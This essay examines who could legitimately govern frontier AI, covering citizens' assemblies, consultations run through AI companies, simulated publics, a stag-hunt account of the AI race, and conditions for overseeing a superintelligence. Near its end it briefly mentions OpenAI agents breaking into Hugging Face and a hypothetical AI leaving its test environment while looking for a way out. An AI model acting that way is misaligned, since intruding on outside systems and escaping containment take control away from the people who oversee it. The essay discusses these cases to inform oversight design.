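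Neither way of counting votes matches who controls frontier AI. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters but only 22% of the world's people. Only Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity, can vote out the government with the most authority over the leading companies, so Dahl's friend has a better case now than he did in 1970.

Scientific experts mainly claim to act in people's interest. In a July 2026 statement, *We Must Act Now*, more than 200 economists and AI researchers asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. The political theorist Hélène Landemore objects in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the statement includes society only as a beneficiary, with no part in the decisions.

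Experts may still have the public's trust. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans preferred independent experts to both the federal government and industry for setting limits on AI. But *Lost in Translation* (2025) mentions polling that found people wanted the companies developing AI to regulate it. If public trust depends this much on the poll, it is a weak basis for letting anyone decide how much danger other people should bear. The public also has no direct way to dismiss an expert. The General Assembly could decline to renew the UN's scientific panel, but governments would make that decision.

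People chosen by lot would resemble humanity most closely, although a world assembly would have to be large. If it had 100 members in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Only about 20 countries have enough people to expect even one seat, and Kenya, with more than 50 million, isn't among them. An assembly of 1,000 would have about seven Kenyans. The members could explain their conclusions and would have no re-election campaign to pay for. But voters couldn't remove them, and whoever organised the assembly would choose the question they answered, so it's important that the organisers are accountable to someone.

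### Users and campaigners

AI companies can reach far more people than any assembly. Landemore reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, that Meta AI has also reported a billion, and that Gemini has more than 900 million. She wants the companies to use these services to ask people everywhere what AI should do and what it should never be allowed to do. Since many people use more than one service, the combined total could be between an eighth and just over a third of humanity. Even in rich countries, many people do not use a chatbot every week. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* puts weekly use at 37% in Britain, 47% in the United States and 65% in Spain.

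Users are also a biased sample of the people AI affects. They have already found the product worth using, while a translator who lost her job to it may not have an account.

Landemore concedes that consulting users would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on those documents and corrected the exclusion. This is a fair point about documents that people can amend. But American women waited more than 130 years after the Constitution for a nationwide right to vote, and a decision to build superintelligence might leave no time for corrections. Landemore's plan partly allows for this, because slower and more inclusive deliberation would revise the users' first draft if there were time.

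Civil society groups could speak for the translator, but they have had little influence at international AI summits. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite these groups to speak but mostly exclude them from setting agendas and making decisions. At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, civil society could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister addressed heads of state and senior executives.

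If campaigners gained more influence, it would matter more who had chosen them. Members of a teachers' union can vote out its leaders. A research charity usually answers to its trustees and donors, and the people it claims to speak for may never have heard of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other pressures on organisations that nobody elected, such as courts, rival groups and the fear of a bad reputation. These can restrain a charity that lies or wastes money, but they do much less to correct an honest, competent one that is wrong about what people want.

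### Boards that serve humanity

Some AI companies have tried to make their directors responsible for humanity's interests. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had this duty when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The board depended on the company's employees and investors, and the rest of humanity had no part in the dispute.

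Anthropic created a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust with the power to choose some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees may well care about the public, but the public can't appoint or dismiss them. Landemore makes a similar complaint about the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. A small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

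Rose, who used to work at Meta, is more hopeful about company-made institutions. He regards Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts should stay up, as proof that independent experts can settle questions that companies handle badly. The board is probably a good model for judging cases under existing rules, but someone else would still have to decide what the rules for superintelligence should be.

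### Simulated publics

Asking an AI model what people think would be much cheaper than asking the people. Researchers call this silicon sampling. They describe a person to a language model, for example a 34-year-old woman in Poland with a university degree, and have the model answer a survey as that person would. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions gives them a simulated population, which a council could consult as often as it liked.

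Models' answers are a poor guide to what humanity thinks. In June 2026 The Economist asked 25 models questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. Researchers use the survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that all but one of the models fell in the self-expression half of the second scale. Two of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, were further toward self-expression than Sweden. No model reflected the values of Latin American or African countries.

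The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. According to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes The Economist at length, Talkie rated God as extremely important and said it was very proud to be British. So the choice of training text matters, but a company's nationality seems to matter less than one might expect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries and found that American values persisted in the Chinese models.

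The language of the question can also change the answer. Hannah Waight and colleagues put political questions to several models in 38 languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers favoured its government when the question was in its language rather than in English. A government that censors its newspapers could therefore influence the answers a model gives when it simulates that country's citizens.

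A model with Swedish values might still imitate a Kenyan well, so researchers have to test imitation separately. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested it with 42 survey questions in 30 European countries, using two small open models. When the prompt gave only a person's sex, age and year of birth, the simulated national averages had no relation to the real ones (the median correlation was −0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Adding the person's country raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve it.

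The models seem to have applied one general assumption to everyone in a country, and their answers gave almost no information about how individuals there differed. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries gave more accurate national figures than the models did. On some questions, the models ranked countries in reverse order until Wang labelled the ends of the answer scale in words. Whoever writes the prompt for a simulated public could therefore reverse its opinion by accident or on purpose.

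A simulation can also get the percentage of support for every policy right and still misrepresent which views people hold together. Suppose half of a population favours both a ban on superintelligence and higher taxes, and the other half opposes both. In a simulation, half the people might want only the ban and the other half only the taxes. Both totals would be correct, but no simulated person would hold the same pair of views as a real one.

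Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six models for this fault on two American surveys. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A result of 1 means the simulation covers real people as well as another real sample would.

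The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other (lower is better). A simple program that picked each answer separately, at random but in the same proportions as the real results, scored 1.16 and 1.25. It had the advantage of using those results, and some stronger models or settings matched or beat it in further tests. None beat a standard statistical model that also accounted for which answers tend to go together. A simulation probably does worst at covering people with unusual combinations of views, and they may be the most likely to notice what everyone else has missed.

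Simulations also represent some groups better than others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore that found them more accurate for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) mentions earlier evidence that simulations tend to caricature minorities. It also describes the best result so far, which came from AI agents based on two-hour interviews with real people. The agents predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers.

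These agents could help a council consult the same people repeatedly without taking up their time. But the council would have to interview those people first and give them a way to see and correct their simulations' answers. Otherwise, the simulated Kenyans on a council would at best resemble real ones, and nobody in Kenya would have authorised them or be able to dismiss them.

### Present views and better-informed ones

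Even a perfect record of what people think today might be a poor guide to what they need. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a member of Parliament owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Pitkin explains that Burke saw people's interests as objective and separate from what anyone wanted. Burke later supported freer trade with Ireland, against the wishes of many Bristol merchants, and gave up the seat in 1780 when he saw that he would lose the election.

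Burke's argument about trade was reasonable, and it applies at least as well to AI. Most people have never studied how likely superintelligence is to escape control, and their answers to a poll may depend on how the question is worded. The merchants' position was also reasonable, because they would bear the losses if Burke was wrong, and because a representative who is free to ignore what people say can claim that almost anything is in their interest.

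Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took Burke's side of the argument much further. In 2004 he proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed, and mostly hold back where they conflicted or where it couldn't predict them with confidence.

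Yudkowsky illustrates the basic idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and mistakenly asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this helps Fred more by giving him box B than by obeying him. Yudkowsky also wanted to leave room for moral progress, since an AI that carried out the views of ancient Athens would have preserved slavery. Because the AI would give its programmers' wishes no special weight, rival groups would have less reason to fight over who built it.

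Better-informed people might still disagree, like the dying patient and the healthy parent. Extrapolated volition would then give no answer just when a council most needed one. And if someone's views after years of reflection depend on which arguments she hears first, the programmers have to choose an order, or a way of averaging over many orders, and their choice could change the result.

Accountability is a more serious problem. If the AI said that humanity would want something, nobody could contradict it, because anyone who objected might not know enough yet. Yudkowsky considered letting one person review the outcome and veto it, but not change it. That would be a small safeguard, but this person would have to judge the plans of a far more capable mind, and humanity would have had no part in choosing them. Yudkowsky has since written that the scheme is too complicated for the first advanced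 AI.

The research on simulated publics suggests another reason for caution. Wang found the errors by comparing simulated Poles with real ones, but there is no survey of what Poles would think after a thousand years of reflection. Better models will no doubt imitate people more accurately, but predicting present opinions well would be only weak evidence that a model could predict such distant ones.

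Researchers could test a much shorter extrapolation by having an AI system predict what Kenyans would think about lifting a ban on superintelligence if they studied the question for a month. Organisers could then choose several hundred Kenyans by lot, give them a month to study it, and compare their conclusions with the prediction. If such predictions were usually right, a council might rely on them for minor questions between these exercises. If they were wrong, the council would still have the Kenyans' own answer.

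## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations on AI

Several hundred Kenyans who studied superintelligence for a month would form an unusually thorough citizens' assembly. Most assemblies meet for a few weekends, hear evidence, discuss it and recommend a course of action to whoever set them up. In 2016 the Irish parliament asked an assembly of 99 people, chaired by a judge, what to do about the country's near-total ban on abortion. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. 64% voted to recommend allowing abortion for any reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban, although many politicians had thought the assembly's recommendation went further than the public would.

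Organisers choose members by lottery to avoid the problem with the HFEA's online questionnaire, which attracted people who already had strong views. They usually hold two lotteries. In the first, they might post invitations to 20,000 random addresses. If 4% of the recipients volunteer, they have 800 candidates, probably with too many graduates and retired people. The second lottery draws 100 of them so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. This can correct only for traits that the organisers ask about, so the members may still be more patient or more trusting than their neighbours, since they were willing to give up several weekends.

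Members question the expert witnesses and can often ask to hear from others. They do much of their work in small groups, where a facilitator keeps the most confident people from doing all the talking. The whole assembly then redrafts the groups' proposals and votes on them.

An assembly can be much quicker than Ireland's. In 2024, fraudulent advertisements in Taiwan were using AI to impersonate famous people. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, had text messages sent to 200,000 random phone numbers, and 447 of the people who volunteered met online in groups of ten. An AI system in each group showed transcripts, summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet people to speak. Members had to convince the other nine people in their group before an idea could go forward. Their proposals included making platforms pay for losses from such advertisements. Taiwan's parliament passed a law with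 support from several parties, and by 2025 these advertisements had fallen by 94%, though only part of that fall can be credited to the assembly, because it also depended on the law and its enforcement.

Tang notes that the most drastic proposals never advanced beyond the table discussions. That is probably good when the subject is advertising, but a drastic proposal about superintelligence might be the right one, and a single determined optimist or pessimist at each table could block it.

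### The Global Assembly of 2021

Because nobody has a list of everyone in the world, the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis had a computer pick 100 places from a population density map, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near each place found a total of 675 people willing to take part. A second lottery chose 100 of them as core members, balanced by sex, age, education, region and attitude to climate change. The core members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, and anyone else could hold a community assembly using similar materials.

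The core members presented a declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, that November. One of its proposals was to make severe environmental destruction an international crime. António Guterres praised the assembly, but the negotiators had no duty to respond to it, and the declaration had no visible effect on what they agreed.

In a later evaluation, researchers led by Nicole Curato of the University of Canberra concluded that a global assembly was feasible and that its members had treated each other with respect, despite great differences in wealth and schooling. But they found that it had little influence on the negotiations, for which governments had settled most of their positions long before. Many members also relied on interpreters, which used up time, and members had few chances to explore their disagreements in depth.

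The assembly was also small for the population it represented. If 1% of the world's people hold a view, that is about 80 million people, but an assembly of 100 members chosen at random has a 37% chance of including none of them. An assembly of 1,000 would almost certainly include a few.

Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe plans for a permanent successor that would begin with climate and could later take up AI. Its first assembly was more closely connected to the talks because the organisers worked with the Brazilian government, host of the 2025 climate conference. According to Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 100 people chosen by lot spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject, then made recommendations.

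### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore would ideally hold assemblies on AI in as many countries as possible, followed by a global one. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed a global assembly alongside local ones. By August 2026, Landemore feared there was no longer time to hold national assemblies before a global one, so she proposed starting with the fastest method and adding slower ones if there is time.

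In the first tier, users would answer questions through ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services. AI models would condense the answers into a draft "constitution" within months. Landemore wants results for each region as well as for the world, because people in Africa and India may care more about development and control of their own data, while Western users may care more about privacy.

In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems serving only as facilitators, and could replace parts of it. The third tier would consist of local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. Their conclusions would go to a global citizens' assembly, ideally convened by the UN. This assembly could ratify, amend or discard the earlier texts. If AI developed too fast for the third tier, the earlier draft would still be available.

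Landemore concedes that the first tier has serious limits besides its unrepresentative users. The models that summarise the answers could slant the summaries towards their own values, which are often secular and individualist. If one company's model wrote the draft, outsiders would have only that model's account of how it turned the answers into the text. She suggests having several models debate and recording the positions they abandon, but a few companies would still control all the models. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so several might overlook the same minority.

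Outsiders could check the summary by reading a random sample of the hundreds of millions of answers. With a sample of 10,000, they could estimate the share of users who made a particular demand to within about one percentage point. If 8% wanted a ban on superintelligence and the draft didn't mention one, the companies would have to explain why. But this would work only if the companies let someone else draw the sample.

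No court could enforce the finished constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence because campaigners cite it and governments damage their reputations by flouting it. The comparison is fair but not very encouraging, because the UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948 and the two main treaties that turned its principles into law took effect only in 1976. Landemore adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. That might persuade a small country to take part, but probably not the United States.

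### What AI companies have tried

AI companies have tested parts of the first two tiers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, and the one trained on the public's was about as capable as the other and less biased in some areas. Anthropic chose one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, and added it to Claude's constitution when it released Claude 3 in 2024.

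In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The users lived in 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. The interviews took a week, which makes the speed of Landemore's first tier believable. But the users spoke only to the interviewer, so they never had to answer anyone who disagreed with them.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, received nearly 1,000 applications and gave ten teams $100,000 each to build ways of consulting the public. OpenAI wrote in its call for applications, quoted in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, that the experiments were not meant to be binding, "at least for now". Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach would allow. OpenAI went a little further in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people how its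 models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to act, and adopted some of the changes the answers implied.

Meta held the largest consultations in which participants talked to each other. In 2022, it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two later Community Forums, each with more than 1,000 people by Landemore's count, discussed generative AI, including how open chatbots should be about what they are and how long companies should keep people's data.

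In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab that worked on the forums, wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that a small group still often sets the rules for AI behind closed doors. The forums had apparently given the public no way to find out those rules.

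| Exercise | Who took part | Effect on a product or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | One new principle for Claude |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | None that Landemore mentions |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams and the people they consulted | Prototypes, though a separate survey later changed the Model Spec |
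| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–24 | Nearly 6,500 people, then over 1,000 twice | None that Landemore mentions |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 people | Fed into a law on fraudulent advertisements |
| British classroom discussions, 2025 | More than 1,000 students | Changes to government standards for AI in schools |

In the British exercise, the Department for Education commissioned a toolkit that teachers used to run discussions over six weeks. Students stressed that they did not want AI to weaken their relationships with teachers. Davies, whose organisation Connected by Data worked on the project, says the project led the department to change its standards. The exercise involved far fewer people than Anthropic's interviews, but the department, like Taiwan's ministry, asked for views while it was writing rules on the subject, and this seems to matter more than the number of participants.

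### A Citizens' Track at the UN

The Citizens' Track is a proposal to give public discussions of AI a regular place in the UN's Global Dialogue, so that the Dialogue's organisers would expect the results. Its supporters published a white paper on 6 July 2026, the day the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) lists Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organisations behind the proposal, and says the Swiss foreign ministry provided some of the initial funding.

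Under this plan, communities around the world would hold their own assemblies on questions the Dialogue had chosen. Their conclusions would reach the diplomats through what the white paper calls docking points. These could be a chance to influence the agenda beforehand, a slot in the main programme or a video link that lets assembly members question experts. Davies also wants someone to track what the diplomats do with the public's contributions and tell the participants. He asks for the UN's scientific panel to report what is known about public attitudes to AI.

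The supporters have collected more than 80 public exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The organisers asked different questions in different ways, so it would be misleading to combine the participants' answers and present them as humanity's verdict. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations from longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. Community conversations and community assemblies that anyone can join can reveal concerns that officials have missed, but they can't show how many people share those concerns.

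At a planning meeting in March 2026, some participants objected to the name "citizens' assembly" because the word "citizen" can exclude immigrants and refugees, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). An assembly that drew its members from electoral registers would also exclude many of them in practice.

The Dialogue did not seem designed with assemblies in mind. Its rules for the Geneva meeting did not allow people to attend in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, so an assembly member chosen by lot would have needed an organisation to register them. In September 2026 the campaign was still running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027, so the organisers need to settle the questions soon to give assemblies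 time to answer them. Even a perfect way for assemblies to contribute would connect the public to a body that can't itself slow down or stop anything.

### Pacing AI as a stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang also make a more ambitious proposal, that a citizens' assembly could help rivals slow down together. It was published on 23 September, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower improvement in AI's abilities and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang point out that even if everyone is sincere, no company wants to slow down alone, and neither does the United States or China.

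Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag, and goes after the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. People often describe the AI race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

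In AI development, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. With two developers, the game might look like this. Each cell shows how good the outcome is for developer A, then for developer B, using invented numbers.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to slow down, A does better by slowing down too (4 instead of 3). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (2 instead of 0). It is therefore stable for both to slow down or for both to race, although both developers prefer slowing down together. Let p be the probability A assigns to B slowing down. On average, slowing down is worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. A should slow down only if 4p exceeds p + 2, which requires p to be above two-thirds.

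More rivals make this much harder. Suppose there are five developers and a single racer ruins the slowdown for everyone. Even if A thinks each of the other four is 90% likely to slow down, and that they decide independently, the chance that all four will is only 65.6%, just under the 66.7% that A needs. All five could therefore race even if each is sincere and fairly trusting.

Landemore and Tang argue that the way out is assurance rather than force. Rivals need to be able to verify whether the others are slowing down, and they need a witness they all believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of this verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk levels they use, so a rival, especially a rival government, has little reason to be reassured. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's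 diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

It is doubtful that the most powerful players are in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. A player that values a lead more than a mutual slowdown will race even when it is certain that the other will slow down, so having a witness confirm the slowdown won't change its decision. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated, which suggests that he places a low value on a mutual slowdown. Amodei does value one, but thinks that companies in democracies can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Beijing probably sees this more as an attempt to weaken China than as an invitation to cooperate. China's foreign ministry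 responded with a warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition".

A serious accident might change these values by convincing both governments that a lead is worth much less than they had thought, as the Cuban missile crisis made Washington and Moscow more willing to limit nuclear tests. The game would then be a stag hunt, and assurance would be very valuable.

Even so, an assembly would be poorly placed to judge whether anyone was cheating. A hundred people chosen by lot can't tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, so they would have to rely on what inspectors told them. If China distrusted the inspectors, it would have no more reason to trust the assembly. Some members would also live under governments that could pressure them by threatening their families.

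Rival governments have reassured each other more directly, through mutual inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to check what came out of it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government could rely on its own inspectors, so neither needed a third party to vouch for the other. American and Chinese inspectors at each other's data centres would face harder technical problems, but each government would have more reason to believe its own inspectors than a citizens' assembly.

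An assembly would be better suited to deciding what the inspectors should look for. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable and how slow AI development must be, and if American companies choose the limit, others will think it was designed to suit those companies. An assembly could also speak for the many countries that have no inspectors at any data centre but would be harmed by a disaster. If both rivals accepted the assembly's limit in advance, each would find it harder to claim later that the other had written the rules.

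### What to leave to an assembly

A citizens' assembly takes months to organise, and AI may change a great deal before the assembly reports. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues that making room for deliberation may be a way to slow decisions down on purpose, enough to make them legitimate and safe. That works when a government can make everyone wait, but if developers carry on in the meantime, the assembly's recommendations will come late. A standing assembly would avoid the set-up time, and a recent report described by the University of Edinburgh recommends one on AI for Britain.

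Ordinary people know little about AI, and some of what they believe is wrong. Assemblies give them time to learn, but critics doubt that even several months would be enough for questions this complicated. They would not let an assembly set AI policy, just as they would not let one design a vaccine programme. This objection is persuasive for questions of fact, but much less so for deciding how much danger to accept in return for a cure.

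The two kinds of question are hard to separate because experts disagree so much about the danger. Members might hear one witness put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.1%. They couldn't settle who was right, but they could decide how cautious to be given that disagreement. They would also need to avoid all getting their opinions from the same chatbot between sessions.

Organisers can influence the result more than any member. They choose the question and most of the witnesses, and they often write the first draft of the conclusions. If an AI company asked, "How should we make superintelligence safe?", the members might never discuss whether to build it. One safeguard is to let people chosen by lot set the agenda. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 such people has chosen the topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019. Another would be to give the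 same question to two assemblies with different organisers, perhaps one in Brazil and one in India. If they reached similar conclusions, it would be harder to attribute the result to the organisers.

Most citizens' assemblies cannot compel anyone to act on their proposals. In 2019 President Macron promised to submit the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them as regulations. The convention's 150 members made 149 proposals. The government rejected some and weakened many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

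A government could commit itself more firmly. The Belgian parliament involved has to explain publicly why it rejects a recommendation, and Ireland put its assembly's main conclusion to the voters. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes Kevin Frazier's plan to give an American assembly some influence through federal contracts. After three months of training, a council of 100 people would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool written by AI companies and others. The government could then favour models that followed one of them. Companies that wanted government contracts would have a good reason to comply, but the council could choose only among texts written by others.

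The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the emphasis on temporary assemblies and argues that researchers should pay more attention to the lasting publics that democracy depends on. This is a good point about power, because an assembly's members go home after its last weekend and can't respond as a trade union can, by striking, if the government later breaks its promise. An assembly will therefore probably need unions, parties or campaigners to take up its conclusions.

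These objections are weaker if assemblies do only what they do well. They could decide in advance what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and later review whether officials and companies respected those decisions. They should not diagnose technical incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, somebody had to read the logs and stop the intrusion quickly, which a hundred people meeting at weekends could not have done. Publishing the details too early might also have helped others to copy the intrusion.

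A citizens' assembly could set limits in advance for a regulator that has to act quickly. A year before an incident, for example, it might decide that the regulator may shut down any AI system that enters outsiders' computers, for up to 30 days and without first proving serious damage, but must then justify the decision in public. When an incident occurred, the regulator could act within the hour. Some months later, a new assembly could examine whether the regulator had stayed within those limits and whether the company had told the truth. Its members would have to learn what happened from investigators, so they should be able to call investigators who disagree with each other.

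## Whether people can oversee what they cannot fully check

Assembly members who hear two investigators disagree still have to decide which one to believe. Suppose one says that an AI system left its test environment because of a faulty setting, and the other says that it had been searching for a way out. The evidence is several million lines of logs, which the members can't read. Engineers could read some of them, but would need an AI system to go through the rest. Most engineers who know such systems also work for AI companies or used to. A body that speaks for the public may therefore know too little to oversee AI unless it depends on the companies or on AI itself.

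American aviation regulators had this problem with the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's planes, because they know the planes best and the agency has too few engineers. While developing the MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful. Key FAA officials didn't know, so they couldn't use the agency's legal authority to demand changes. The software later played a part in both MAX crashes.

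### Why being right is not enough

One response is to put the people who know most in charge. Philosophers call this epistocracy, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. Knowing better gives people authority over those who know less.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts the first two and rejects the third. To someone who claims political power because of superior knowledge, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

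Estlund thinks authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Views such as the belief that one race should rule the others don't count as reasonable. Claims to expertise usually fail this test because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. If one religion is true, its followers know something important, but that doesn't entitle them to govern everyone else. In a debate on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argued against giving economists or college graduates extra votes, because citizens could reasonably doubt that the benefits of the education outweigh the biases that may come with it. The same doubt seems reasonable about engineers who own shares in an AI company.

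Competence still matters. Tossing a coin is a fair way to decide, but hardly anyone would feel bound by laws made that way. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding out who is guilty. A council on AI would similarly need to do better than chance, though it wouldn't have to be the most accurate body available.

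Jason Brennan, another philosopher, replies that incompetent decisions also treat people unjustly. The economist Bryan Caplan's blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* summarises the argument. Brennan agrees that expertise isn't enough to justify power, but claims that ignorance and irrationality can disqualify someone from holding it. Jurors who convict a defendant without listening to the evidence treat the defendant unjustly, even if the court selected them fairly. A council that approved a dangerous model without reading the safety report would do the same to everyone the model put at risk.

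Brennan is right about the council. But if somebody has to decide who is too incompetent to take part, people can reasonably disagree about who should decide, and Estlund's objection applies again. It is easier to justify a rule that covers every member, for example that nobody votes before hearing the evidence and questioning the people who produced it. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, argues that Estlund's objection doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy, but also concludes that greater expertise doesn't necessarily justify greater authority.

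Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* explains why deferring to experts may not help. An expert's authority is useful when it makes up for other people's unreliability, so it fails if they are about as unreliable at following the expert as at judging for themselves. Assembly members who can't tell which investigator has understood the logs may be no better at telling which one is the real expert.

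Elections offer a partial solution. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already puts more competent people in power, in a way that avoids the usual objections to epistocracy. Voters can choose someone because she seems to know more than they do and remove her if they were mistaken, but this works only if they eventually discover the mistake.

### Six tests of authority

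In an April 2026 paper, Rost considers what happens when people cannot oversee what they cannot fully check. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. The paper sets out six conditions that any AI in a governing role should meet, and first applies them to institutions run by people.

Rost then imagines a superintelligence with one limited job, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People could suspend or replace it, and its mandate would need regular renewal. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job.

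| Condition | Test on an existing institution | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: it has the right to decide | A secret program advised American judges on sentences, but could not set them | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability: outsiders can see, question and punish | Central banks mostly pass | Badly weakened, though technical progress may help |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators gave up power while social pressure held | Unsolved |
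| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its power | The European Commission partly passes | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it decides only what lower levels can't | National parliaments can object to EU proposals, but not block them | Fails, though better design may help |
| Resilience: its failure doesn't bring down everything else | Financial rules improved after 2008, but not enough | Fails, though better design may help |

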